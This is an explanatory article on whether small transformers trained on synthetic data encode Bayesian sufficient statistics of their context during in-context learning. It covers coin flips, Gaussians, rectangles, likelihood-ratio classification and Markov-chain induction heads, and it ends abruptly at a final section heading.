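# Do Transformers Represent Sufficient Statistics of Their Context During In-Context Learning?

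## Sufficient statistics and what it means to represent one

In-context learning is the adaptation of a language model's predictions to examples in its input while the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, describe a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and breaks off after "Marie Curie was". The language model GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". Two examples convey the task, although nobody explicitly trained GPT-3 to learn from examples. Researchers first used the term for prompts like this one, but *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies it to a broader range of abilities. Many experiments use even simpler input, such as a series of coin flips,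 and the model has to predict the next flip.

To estimate a coin's bias from a series of flips, a statistician needs only the number of heads and the number of flips. Together, these counts are a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything in the data that bears on the unknown quantity. The question is whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, reduces its context (the tokens or examples so far in the current input) to such a summary when it learns in context. Most of the evidence comes from small transformers trained on artificial data, because researchers can then work out the right summary exactly and compare it with what happens inside the network.

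### How a transformer arrives at a prediction

A transformer turns each input token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions by giving each position a weighted average of vectors computed at other positions, with larger weights where a "query" from the receiving position matches a "key" from the sending one. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both operations add their output to the vector already there, and researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream.

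In most of the models discussed here, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the vector at position ten depends only on the first ten tokens. After the last layer, an output head computes next-token probabilities at each position using only the final vector there, which is often called the embedding of the context.

### A coin with a known prior

Suppose a factory makes coins whose probability of heads, θ, varies from coin to coin according to a Beta(2,8) distribution. This prior has mean 0.2 and density proportional to θ(1−θ)⁷. Its parameters act like two heads and eight tails seen before the first flip. Ten flips of one coin then give six heads and four tails, a sequence with likelihood θ⁶(1−θ)⁴. By Bayes' rule, the posterior, which is the distribution over the unknown parameter after seeing the context, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. That product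 is proportional to θ⁷(1−θ)¹¹, so the posterior is Beta(8,12).

To predict the next flip, one averages over the posterior:

p(next | context) = ∫ p(next | θ) p(θ | context) dθ

The result is the posterior predictive, which for this coin is 8/20 = 0.4, between the prior mean of 0.2 and the observed frequency of 0.6. The order of the flips doesn't affect it. Six heads in ten flips can occur in 210 orders, and all of them give 0.4. The 1,024 possible sequences of ten flips therefore reduce to eleven cases, one for each number of heads.

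A statistic is sufficient for a parameter if the distribution of the data given the statistic does not depend on the parameter. For example, if a coin with probability θ of heads lands heads six times in ten flips, each of the 210 possible orders is equally likely whatever θ is, so the order carries no further information about θ. Predictive sufficiency is a related property defined in terms of the next observation, without reference to a parameter. A summary S of the context is predictively sufficient if it gives the same prediction as the whole context: p(next | context) = p(next | S).

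Which summary is sufficient depends on the prior as well as the data. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, works through a case with only two possible coins, equally likely, one landing heads with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. The posterior odds of the first coin are 4 raised to the power of heads minus tails, so this difference is sufficient. Two heads and a tail give the same predicted probability of heads as one head, 0.68. Under the Beta(2,8) prior, the same two records give 4/13 and 3/11, about 0.31 and 0.27, so the difference no longer suffices. Anyone looking for a sufficient statistic inside a network therefore has to know what mixture of tasks the network was trained on.

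### Why training on many tasks favours the Bayesian prediction

A network trained on coins from this factory never receives θ. Each training sequence comes from a fresh coin, the network outputs a probability q for heads, and training reduces the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the outcome that occurred. When a sequence opens with six heads in ten flips, the posterior predictive probability of heads is 0.4, so four in ten such training sequences continue with heads. The average loss on that next flip is −0.4 log q − 0.6 log(1−q), which is smallest at q = 0.4. Outputting the raw frequency, 0.6, would raise the average loss by about 0.08 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms).

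The same holds for any family of tasks. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) proved that the expected log loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior predictive to the network's prediction. This divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. So the posterior predictive is the best possible prediction under the training distribution, and training approaches it without computing a posterior. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) gives the equivalent result for squared error, where the in-context error is the sum of the network's distance from the Bayesian predictor and the posterior variance, which no network can remove.

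These are statements about the optimum, and a trained network may not reach it. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for reaching it: some setting of the weights must implement the Bayesian prediction, and training must find that setting. "Bayesian" here means that the prior is the mixture of tasks in the training data, regardless of what anyone believes about coins in general.

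Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) derived this argument in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* for networks with memory that train on many tasks. Two papers from late 2021 applied the Bayesian view to in-context learning. Xie and colleagues, whom the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits with the first Bayesian interpretation of it, modelled each training document as the product of one hidden "concept". A model that predicts such documents well must infer the concept from the text so far, and it can use the same inference on a prompt whose examples share a concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's most likely answer becomes optimal as examples accumulate, provided the concept is distinct enough from the alternatives, even though a string of separate examples looks unlike any training document. Their proof assumes a model that fits the training distribution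 perfectly, and it establishes what such a model must output but not how the model computes it.

Müller and colleagues instead chose the prior themselves, sampled artificial datasets from it, and trained a transformer to predict held-out labels. On Gaussian processes, a class of random functions for which the exact posterior predictive has a formula, the network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. The method has since been used for predicting tabular data, Bayesian optimisation and causal inference, according to *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025).

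### The weak claim is almost true by definition

If training does reach the optimum, the network's final embedding is a sufficient statistic of the context, provided the sequences are exchangeable, meaning that reordering their elements does not change their probability. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024) proves this. Let f be the part of the network that turns a context into its final embedding, and let g be the output head. If g applied to f gives the exact next-token distribution at every position, then the head computes the right prediction from the embedding alone, so the embedding is predictively sufficient. By a textbook result, predictive sufficiency and ordinary sufficiency are equivalent for exchangeable sequences, so the embedding is also sufficient in the ordinary sense.

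Zhang and colleagues used this reasoning to identify what an embedding should contain in three settings. It should contain the sufficient statistic when the data are independent draws from an unknown distribution, the posterior over the hidden state when the data come from a process whose hidden state changes, and the posterior over the hypotheses when there is a finite list of them. They then trained probes to look for these quantities in small transformers and largely found them.

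The proposition itself requires very little, though. If a network copies all ten flips into its final vector and leaves the arithmetic to the output head, its embedding is sufficient, because the full data are always a sufficient statistic. A network whose final vector contained only the number 0.4 would also meet the predictive condition. Any perfect predictor meets it, however it computes its answers, because the output head receives only the embedding.

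Chedid, using a decomposition from earlier work on information sufficiency, divides a model's excess log loss into two parts: the information about the next token that the embedding has lost, and the head's error in using the information that remains. Suppose two equally common contexts have next-token distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) but produce the same embedding. The head's best prediction is then (0.5, 0.5), which gives an excess loss of about 0.368 nats, all from lost information. Predicting (0.6, 0.4) instead adds about 0.020 nats of head error. Neither part can be negative, so a model with small total excess loss must have lost little information. Good predictions are therefore enough to establish the weak claim, that the final embedding is predictively sufficient or nearly so, without examining the network's internals.

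Researchers usually mean something stronger when they write that a transformer "represents" a sufficient statistic. This claim has three parts, and a transformer can satisfy some without satisfying the others.

The summary might be compact, meaning that the embedding separates the eleven possible head counts and discards all other differences among the 1,024 possible records. It might be explicit, meaning that a simple function, usually a linear one, can read the statistic off the activations. It might also be used, meaning that later layers compute the prediction from it. A network could carry an easily readable head count that no later layer uses, or use the count in a form that no linear function recovers. Sufficient statistics are not unique, since any one-to-one recoding of one is also sufficient. The pair "six heads, ten flips", the posterior parameters (8, 12) and the frequency together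 with the position all carry the same information, but a linear function that reads one of them may miss another.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) makes the explicit claim, reporting that the residual stream of small transformers encodes a belief over categories, which a normalisation step then converts into an approximate posterior. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead defines Bayesian behaviour by outputs alone and notes that this definition requires no explicit posterior anywhere in the network. Both usages are legitimate, but they need different evidence.

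### Rereading the context or carrying a summary

Compactness is less of a question for a recurrent network, the older design that reads one token at a time into a state of fixed size. After ten coin flips, the network retains only that state, and if the state is small, it has to hold something like the counts of heads and tails. Ortega and colleagues describe the memory of a well-trained recurrent network as a state machine over sufficient statistics. One more head moves the machine from "six heads in ten flips" to "seven in eleven", regardless of the order of the earlier flips.

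A transformer is under no such constraint, because attention can access every earlier position each time the network makes a prediction. For the coin, one attention operation with equal weights over the ten flips returns their average, 0.6. Combined with the position, this gives (6 + 2)/(10 + 10) = 0.4. At the eleventh flip, the same operation computes the statistic again from all eleven flips, without using the average from position ten.

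*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) considers this a defect. It argues that ordinary training gives a transformer no incentive to compress its history, because attention can look up past tokens as needed. The paper adds a second training objective, in which the network's current final vector and the next token are used to predict the next final vector. It proves that a network that meets both objectives perfectly holds a complete summary of its history.

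Rereading also has a limitation. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) points out that a transformer can apply only a fixed number of transformations to its internal state, one per layer, so it cannot keep updating a state for long if every token requires an update. Counts and averages avoid this problem because attention can add up any number of examples in one step. A statistic is harder to compute by rereading if each token changes it in a way that depends on its previous value, so we would expect a transformer to approximate it or use a shortcut.

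### Enough for the next token, or for the whole future

The definition of predictive sufficiency above covers only the next token, so a summary can satisfy it and still lack the information needed to predict later tokens. In the coin example, four heads in five flips give a posterior of Beta(6,9) and a prediction of 6/15, or 0.4, the same prediction as six heads in ten. One more head would raise the prediction to 7/16 (about 0.44) in the first case and 9/21 (about 0.43) in the second. A vector that holds only the number 0.4 gives the right prediction for the next flip in both cases, but it cannot distinguish them, so it cannot give the right prediction for the flip after that. The prediction is a sufficient statistic for this coin's bias only when combined with the number of flips, so the proposition's step from predictive to ordinary sufficiency needs some care.

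*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example. The training data consist of two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. The second letter is always C, so a perfect next-token predictor can give the contexts "A" and "B" the same embedding, although one sequence will end in A and the other in B. To predict the last letter, the network looks back at the first. Hu and colleagues conclude that perfect next-token prediction does not guarantee that the final embedding is sufficient for predicting the whole future.

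Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) develop a theory of the stricter standard in *Computational Mechanics*. They group two histories together exactly when both imply the same distribution over all futures, and prove that these groups are the smallest summary that still predicts as well as possible. For a process that moves between hidden states, the belief state (the posterior over the hidden state, given the tokens so far) is also sufficient for predicting the whole future. Hu et al. and Teoh et al. use "belief state" more loosely, for any summary that is sufficient in this sense.

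*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect a transformer to meet this standard even though its training rewards only next-token prediction. Two contexts can lead to the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones, and a predictor that has discarded the difference between the contexts will then do worse. This is a theorem for recurrent networks. Shai and colleagues hypothesize that in transformers, too, the information must be present at each position, though it may be spread over several layers and absent from the last. But a transformer can also leave the information at the position where it first appeared. If the two sequences are lengthened to ACCA and BCCB, no layer at the second position has to represent the first letter, because attention can retrieve it at the third.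 Experiments have to test whether trained networks hold more information than they need.

### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest experiment compares the network's predictions with the exact posterior predictive. *Universal priors* (2026) does this for estimation under an unknown prior, using a short list of candidate priors so that the exact Bayesian estimator is easy to compute. It deliberately uses priors on which this estimator does not do uniformly well. The transformer's distance from the estimator was small relative to the estimator's own regret, its shortfall against the best achievable performance. If both had been nearly perfect, their agreement would have meant little. Matching predictions are informative to the extent that rival methods would have predicted something else, such as 0.6 for a network that reports frequencies or 0.2 for one that ignores the context. They support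 the weak claim on the kind of data tested, but they cannot separate two procedures that give the same answers. For linear regression, where the Bayesian answer is the ridge estimate, several procedures come close to that answer.

Researchers test whether a statistic is explicit by training a probe, a small and usually linear model, to read a quantity such as the head count from a network's activations. Success shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the representation is compact. The head count is the sum of the flips, so a linear probe would recover it perfectly from a verbatim copy of the context. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried to decode the individual earlier tokens, which a compact summary should have lost. They looked for the variance of Gaussian data as well as the mean, because a network trained to predict the next value would need the mean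 anyway. Shai and colleagues fitted their probe on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest, then repeated the fit with the targets shuffled among inputs, to rule out the possibility that a flexible probe was producing the pattern by itself. They also acknowledge the method's main limit, which is that finding a posterior in the activations does not show whether the network uses it.

Another approach is to change the context in ways that preserve the statistic and check whether the output stays the same. For coin flips, this means reordering them. Numerical data allow other changes too; if the mean is sufficient, the observations 1 and 5 can be replaced with 2 and 4. Chen and colleagues treat such invariance as a necessary condition for Bayesian behaviour and turn it into a statistical test, for models in which observations are independent given the parameter and come from a standard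 family of distributions. A clear failure is evidence against exact Bayesian inference, even if the network's implicit prior is unknown. The size of the failure also matters, because no trained network will be exactly invariant. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues test whether the difference in output is zero on average, but this can miss deviations in opposite directions that cancel out. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a network can be invariant for other reasons. A network that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly invariant, and the transformer of Müller and colleagues is invariant to the order of its examples by construction, since it receives no information about their positions.

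Only intervention directly tests whether the network uses the information it encodes. The experimenter changes an activation and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. When the new value comes from a run on another input, the technique is called patching. In the coin example, if some direction in the residual stream encodes the number of heads, then moving the activation along it from "six" to "eight", with the number of flips unchanged, should raise the output from 0.4 to (8 + 2)/20 = 0.5. The exact value matters because many other hypotheses also predict a rise. Replacing the entire final embedding with one from another context always produces the other context's prediction, because the output head has no other input, so the experiment is informative only in earlier layers or on a small part of the vector. An edit can also fail to produce the predicted change even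 when the network uses the count, because the edit may push the activations into a region that no real input reaches, or the network may compute the same count along a second route that the edit doesn't change.

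## Independent draws: coins, Gaussians and rectangles

When observations are independent draws from a familiar distribution, textbooks give the sufficient statistic, and an experimenter can look for it directly. Researchers first did this with recurrent networks. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs, a common recurrent design, on sequences of 20 draws from Bernoulli (coin-flip), categorical, exponential and Gaussian distributions. The LSTMs' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact Bayesian ones. The researchers then trained small networks to translate the LSTM's memory into the Bayesian sufficient statistics and back, and checked whether a translated state still gave the right predictions.

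Translating the LSTM's memory into the statistics worked well, but translating the statistics back into memory often did not. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the LSTM stores more information than the task requires. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the LSTM in two different states, and no function can turn one pair of counts into both. On bandit tasks, where the network repeatedly chooses between two uncertain rewards, untrained networks often matched the Bayesian states about as closely as trained ones, which is a concern for anyone who decodes statistics from activations. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a large random network sending almost every input history to its own state. The state is then effectively a copy of the data, from which a flexible decoder can compute the statistic.

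### Probes for three known statistics

To study this question, Zhang and colleagues trained three-layer transformers with a residual stream of width 128 on 10,000 sequences of 500 draws from each of three families. The coins come from the Beta(2,8) factory described earlier. In the Gaussian family, both the mean and the precision (one over the variance) are unknown.

| Data | Prior | Sufficient statistic | Posterior after n draws |
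|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Beta(2,8) on the probability of heads | n and the number of heads h | Beta(2 + h, 8 + n − h) |
| Exponential values | Gamma(2,4) on the rate | n and the sum S | Gamma(2 + n, 4 + S) |
| Gaussian values | Gamma(5,1) on the precision τ; mean centred on 1 with precision τ | n, the sum S and the sum of squares | Normal-Gamma, with the mean centred on (1 + S)/(1 + n) |

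A linear probe on the last embedding, fitted on separate sequences and tested on 1,000 more, recovered the Bernoulli mean, the exponential mean, and the Gaussian mean and precision. A linear probe also decoded the moments of the posterior, but less accurately for the higher moments. A probe with a hidden layer did better. That improvement is hard to interpret because the moments are nonlinear functions of the statistics in the table, and a hidden layer can compute part of those functions itself.

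After 500 draws the prior hardly matters. A coin with 250 heads has a posterior mean of 252/510, or 0.494, against a raw frequency of 0.5. Because all the sequences have the same length, the posterior mean is a linear function of the frequency, so a linear probe that can decode the frequency can also decode the posterior mean. The probes therefore show that the embedding contains the evidence from the data, but they can't show that the network has combined it with the prior.

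Decoding the Gaussian mean adds little evidence, because Zhang and colleagues describe the best strategy under their training loss as predicting the mean of the sequence so far. Under this prior, the best single guess for the next value is (1 + S)/(1 + n) regardless of how spread out the draws are, and the spread doesn't affect the best guess at any later position either. A network trained to make that guess could therefore discard the sum of squares without predicting any worse. Zhang and colleagues could still decode the precision with a probe, and they take this as support for the view that the network infers the full sufficient statistic.

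The spread is better evidence than the mean, but a transformer may encode it without having learned to. The average of almost any curved function of the draws depends on their variance, so attention that averages nonlinear features will pick up something about the spread even with random weights. A comparison with an untrained transformer would help to show whether training is responsible, but the 2024 paper doesn't report one.

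Zhang and colleagues also tested the networks on data from shifted priors. Coins with biases drawn from Beta(8,2) mostly land heads, whereas the training coins mostly landed tails. The shifted Gaussian means centre on 5 instead of 1, about eight standard deviations from the centre of the training distribution. The probes still recovered the statistics. This is evidence against the idea that the networks merely sort sequences into types from training, since none of those types would have a mean of 5. The experiment doesn't test which prior the networks use, because after 500 draws the old and new priors lead to nearly the same posterior.

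### What the tenth embedding leaves out

An embedding with 128 dimensions has ample room for a verbatim copy of ten draws. To check whether it held one, Zhang and colleagues probed the embedding at the tenth position of the Gaussian sequences. The probe recovered the mean and standard deviation of the first ten draws. It also recovered the tenth draw perfectly, because the residual stream at that position starts from the vector for that draw. It did not recover the other nine, although its estimates correlated with them.

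Even if the embedding held only the tenth draw and the average of the other nine, that average would correlate at about 0.75 with each of the nine draws under the training prior, because draws from the same sequence share a mean. The noisy estimates are roughly what a compact summary would produce, so it is unlikely that the probe for the mean was adding up an exact list of the draws. However, a linear probe could miss draws that the network had encoded nonlinearly.

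However, the check covers only the tenth embedding. Attention can still read the other nine draws at their own positions, so the tenth embedding could be compact even if the model computes the average at each position without using the previous average.

### One rectangle among 784

In another task, each sequence consists of points scattered uniformly over a rectangle, and the network has to predict the next point. The sides of the rectangle lie on a grid with eight lines in each direction, so there are 28 ways to choose two lines on each axis and 28 × 28 = 784 possible rectangles. A rectangle that contains all n points has likelihood 1/areaⁿ, and one that misses any point has likelihood zero. The posterior therefore depends only on n and on the lowest and highest coordinate along each axis. It sharpens quickly as n grows. For example, if rectangles of area 4 and area 6 both contain all 20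 points, the smaller is about 3,300 (1.5²⁰) times more probable.

Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe, followed by a softmax, to output all 784 posterior probabilities from the last embedding. Its accuracy was 87.3% with 20 points and 99.5% with 50. When the gaps between grid lines alternated between 0.4 and 0.16, accuracy fell to 66% with 20 points and 88.5% with 50. They conclude that the statistic is harder to decode when the task is more difficult.

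Chance gaps in the data explain only a little of the shortfall. A narrow strip at the edge of a rectangle may by chance contain no points, and the most probable rectangle is then too small. But after 20 points, the most probable rectangle, computed from the likelihood, is the true one about 98% of the time on the even grid and more than 90% of the time on the uneven one. The remaining errors come from the network or from the probe, which had about 100,000 weights to fit on at most 19,000 sequences. The accuracies are therefore best read as a lower bound on what the embeddings contain.

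When projected onto their two main directions, the embeddings also cluster by the position of the rectangle's centre and by its extent, so the network has probably learned something about location and size, not just 784 unrelated labels.

### Averages and extremes from one attention formula

The rectangle task calls for extremes, while coins and Gaussians call for sums. It is easy to see how attention computes an average, less so how it finds a maximum. Eppert, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Mean Estimation by In-Context Learning*, show that one formula covers both. When the inputs are single numbers, an attention head computes

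h(x, λ) = Σ xᵢ e^(λxᵢ) / Σ e^(λxᵢ)

where training sets the number λ. At λ = 0 all the weights are equal and the result is the mean. As λ grows, the weight concentrates on the largest value, and as it becomes very negative, on the smallest. Averaging the outputs for λ and −λ then gives the mid-range, halfway between the two extremes. For the values −1, 0 and 4, the mean is 1 and the mid-range is 1.5, and λ = 2 already gives 1.56.

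Eppert and colleagues used this formula to study a problem where the right statistic varies between contexts. Each context holds n draws from either a Gaussian or a uniform distribution of known width, and the network has to estimate the centre without information about which distribution was used. For Gaussian draws, the best estimate is the mean, whose squared error shrinks like 1/n. For uniform draws, the smallest and largest values are sufficient, and the squared error of their midpoint, the mid-range, shrinks like 1/n². At n = 150, the mid-range has about a twenty-fifth of the mean's squared error on uniform data.

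The researchers proved that gradient training drives one pair of heads towards λ = 0 and another towards large λ, while a second layer learns which pair to use. The resulting error is asymptotically optimal on Gaussian data and shrinks at close to the best possible rate on uniform data. In experiments with 150 draws per context, the model's error stayed near the mean's error on Gaussian data, but fell below the mean's error towards the mid-range's on uniform data.

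Eppert and colleagues designed the architecture for this outcome, though. It reserves some heads for estimating and others, with fixed random values of λ, for recognising the distribution. The training target is the true centre instead of the next draw. They observe that the problem is easier to learn when all the parameters are free, but then has many optimal solutions. So an unconstrained transformer could solve the task without containing the mean or the mid-range in such a recognisable form.

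### Choosing between two hypotheses

Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, gave two-layer transformers a classification problem. The context holds 32 points in 16 dimensions, each labeled 0 or 1, and the network has to label one more point, the query x. When the labels are equally common and the distribution of points for each label is known, Bayes' rule makes the log-odds of label 1 equal to the log-likelihood ratio Λ(x) = log p(x | 1) − log p(x | 0).

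In the shifted-means task, both labels have Gaussian distributions with unit variance in every direction. Label 1 centres on k + μ and label 0 on k − μ, where μ is a random direction of length 1 and k is a random shift that both share. The log density of such a Gaussian with centre m is −½‖x − m‖² plus a constant, so

Λ(x) = −½‖x − k − μ‖² + ½‖x − k + μ‖² = 2μᵀ(x − k).

The terms in ‖x‖² cancel, which leaves a linear function of x. In the variance task both centres are zero and only the standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁ differ. The squared terms now have different coefficients and do not cancel:

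Λ(x) = (d/2) log(σ₀²/σ₁²) + ½(1/σ₀² − 1/σ₁²)‖x‖²

Here d is the number of dimensions. If σ₀ = 1, σ₁ = 2 and d = 16, this is 0.375‖x‖² − 11.1, and the decision changes where ‖x‖² is about 29.6.

Λ(x) summarises the query when the parameters are already known, but the network has to learn them from the context. The context has a different sufficient statistic, which is the number of points with each label, together with their sum in the shifted-means task or the sum of their squared lengths in the variance task.

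On the variance task, the transformer labelled 83.0% of queries correctly, against 84.0% for an oracle that knew σ₀ and σ₁. The transformer's output log-odds had a rank correlation of 0.98 with Λ(x), but an ordinary correlation of only 0.60, so it gets the order almost right but compresses the scale. This compression barely raises the log loss, because Λ(x) can exceed 200 in this task, and the loss is nearly the same for log-odds that extreme as for smaller but still confident ones.

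On the shifted-means task, the transformer is close to the best possible for a learner that sees only 32 points. It gets 78.3% correct against the oracle's 84.6%, with an ordinary correlation of 0.86. Chaudhry and Gadkari conclude that the network implements an approximation, but their oracle knows μ and k, which no learner could work out exactly from 32 points. With about 16 points per label in 16 dimensions, the estimated difference between the two centres has a cosine of only about 0.82 with the true direction. A statistician who compared class averages would therefore label about 79% of queries correctly, with log-odds that correlate at about 0.89 with the true ratio.

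The approximation becomes noticeable when the shared shift k is three times larger than in training. The difference between the class averages does not depend on k, so the statistician's accuracy would still be about 79%. The transformer's accuracy fell to 64.7%, and its correlation with Λ(x) fell to 0.57. Zhang and colleagues could still decode their summaries after a shift in the prior, but this network's decision rule works properly only near the range of its training data. The result also depends on the input format, since accuracy was no better than chance when Chaudhry and Gadkari gave each point and its label separate positions instead of adding their vectors together.

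Removing position information, on the other hand, left accuracy at 78.2%. The sufficient statistic does not depend on the order of the examples, and evidently the network does not need it. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) reports a stronger effect on sequences longer than those used in training, where a standard transformer performed poorly but improved without position embeddings. A transformer with order-invariance built in did far better still, with 0.2 million parameters against 9 million.

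Chaudhry and Gadkari applied the output head to intermediate activations, a technique called the logit lens, to find the depth at which the decision forms. On the shifted-means task, the result already correlated with Λ(x) inside the network, rising markedly at the second layer, and some first-layer heads wrote strongly along the output direction. On the variance task, the correlation stayed near zero through both layers and jumped only at the final output. They suggest that first-layer heads contribute directly to the decision in the linear shifted-means task, while the quadratic variance task needs intermediate quantities such as squared lengths.

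The logit lens can detect only information that already points in the output direction, so it could miss class sums present in the first layer in some other direction. Chaudhry and Gadkari did not probe for them, and they describe their evidence about the mechanism as correlational. They show that the output closely tracks the likelihood ratio on familiar data, but a network could do this without storing the context's sufficient statistic anywhere as a separate quantity.

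### Is the statistic stored, and does the network use it?

Zhang and colleagues have better evidence for a stored statistic, since they decoded quantities that the output does not directly reveal. But they probed mainly the last embedding, and a statistic may be present only at some depths. *Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers* (2025) examines a network layer by layer. Each number x in the context is a noisy count with its own hidden mean, and the network has to estimate all the means. Herbert Robbins's classical method estimates the mean behind a count of x as (x + 1)N(x + 1)/N(x), where N(x) is how often x occurs in the context. Another method first fits a distribution to the whole context.

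Probes recovered x at every layer, but they recovered N(x) and the fitted density less well in deeper layers. *Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers* concludes that the network follows neither method and instead learns the Bayesian estimate directly. Probes alone cannot rule out that early layers compute N(x) and later layers overwrite it after use, since this would produce the same decline.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* uses interventions on a very small problem. A hidden cause takes one of two values with equal probability, and two observed effects each agree with it with probability p. The effects are independent given the cause, so each one adds or subtracts log(p/(1 − p)) from the log-odds of the cause. With p = 0.8, one effect gives odds of 4 to 1, two effects that agree give 16 to 1, and two that conflict cancel out. The running total is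 a sufficient statistic for predicting the token that reveals the cause.

The transformers have two layers and about 4,000 parameters. After attention, a direction in their residual stream carries the evidence about the cause. When the researchers moved activations along it, the predicted probabilities of the remaining tokens changed together as Bayes' rule requires. The networks also predicted the cause well for pairs of effects the researchers had withheld from training, where memorised answers would not help. The network therefore both represents this statistic and uses it, which neither the conjugate-family probes nor the likelihood-ratio experiments establish. But the statistic sums at most two observations, and a network that handles two this way might treat 500 coin flips differently.

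## Markov chains: counting tokens and pairs of tokens

The order of observations carries information in a Markov chain, unlike in coin flips or Gaussian draws, because each token depends on the one immediately before it. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) uses Markov chains to test in-context learning. A chain over k possible tokens has a transition matrix P, whose entry Pᵢⱼ is the probability that token j follows token i. For each training sequence, the researchers drew a new random matrix, usually with k = 2 or 3, and generated 100 tokens from it. The transformer never receives the matrix, so it can predict well only by estimating the transition probabilities from the sequence so far.

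### The Bayesian prediction from transition counts

Edelman and colleagues drew each row of the matrix independently from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Its density for row i is proportional to the product of Pᵢⱼ^(αⱼ−1) over all j, where the αs are its parameters. Let cᵢⱼ be the number of times j has followed i in the context. Given the first token, the context has a likelihood equal to the product of Pᵢⱼ^cᵢⱼ over all pairs. Prior times likelihood is again a product of Dirichlet densities, one per row, with parameters cᵢⱼ + αⱼ. The posterior mean of row i is the prediction when the current token is i:

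p(next = j | context) = (cᵢⱼ + αⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Σₘ αₘ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of transitions out of i. Edelman and colleagues mostly set every α to 1, which makes all possible rows equally likely and reduces the formula to (cᵢⱼ + 1)/(Nᵢ + k). So the Bayesian answer is computed from constants and bigram counts, which are the counts of ordered pairs of adjacent tokens.

Take the context 0 1 0 2 0 1 1 0 with three possible tokens. Its seven transitions give this table:

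| Current token | followed by 0 | followed by 1 | followed by 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The context ends in 0, so the prediction uses only the first row. Adding one to each count and dividing by 3 + 3 gives probabilities of 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6 for the tokens 0, 1 and 2.

A cruder predictor uses unigram counts, which record only how often each token has occurred. Token 0 has occurred four times, token 1 three times and token 2 once. Adding one to each count gives the prediction (5/11, 4/11, 2/11). The unigram predictor therefore gives 0 the highest probability, while the bigram predictor gives it the lowest because 0 has never followed 0 in this context.

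The formula is slightly inaccurate for this experiment because it ignores weak evidence about the matrix from the first token. Edelman and colleagues drew that token from the chain's stationary distribution, the long-run frequencies of its tokens, which depends on the matrix. The error becomes negligible as the context grows.

### The statistical induction head

A two-layer transformer without feed-forward networks can find the row of counts it needs. Edelman and colleagues prove this by writing down the weights. The vector at each position has three blocks of k numbers, and at the start only the first block is in use. It holds the token at that position in one-hot form, with a 1 in the slot for that token and 0 elsewhere. On the context above, the computation at the last position runs as follows:

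1. In the first layer, every position attends to the position just before it and copies that token into its second block. Position 4, for example, now holds the pair "2, preceded by 0".
2. In the second layer, the last position sends out its own token, 0, as the query. Each position offers its second block, the preceding token, as the key. The score is a large constant c where the two agree and zero elsewhere, so positions 2, 4 and 6 match.
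3. The softmax, which turns scores into weights that sum to one, gives each of the three matching positions a weight of almost exactly 1/3.
4. Attention averages the tokens at those positions, which are 1, 2 and 1. The result, (0, 2/3, 1/3), goes into the third block, and the output layer reads it from there.

An ordinary induction head, a circuit that researchers had already found in language models, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Edelman and colleagues call their version a statistical induction head because it averages over all earlier occurrences.

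The attention patterns in their trained networks match this design. By the end of training, the first layer attends to the previous token, and the second layer, at the last position, attends to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers with feed-forward networks on chains over ten tokens. They cut the connections between components one at a time, replacing the vector each connection carries with its average over many inputs, and measured how much the output changed. The connections that mattered formed an induction head, although most of its queries, keys and values passed through the first feed-forward network, which the hand-built version doesn't have. With small adjustments, networks restricted to the traced circuits kept much of their performance.

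The circuit needs two layers because the second layer selects positions by their preceding token, and each position receives that information only in the first layer. In Edelman and colleagues' experiments, one-layer transformers never did noticeably better than the unigram prediction, even with eight times as much training. Language models also depend on this previous-token information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes an experiment in which Olsson and colleagues built the previous token's contribution directly into the attention computation of one-layer language models. The models then acquired an in-context learning ability that one-layer models otherwise never develop.

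### Where the added constant comes from

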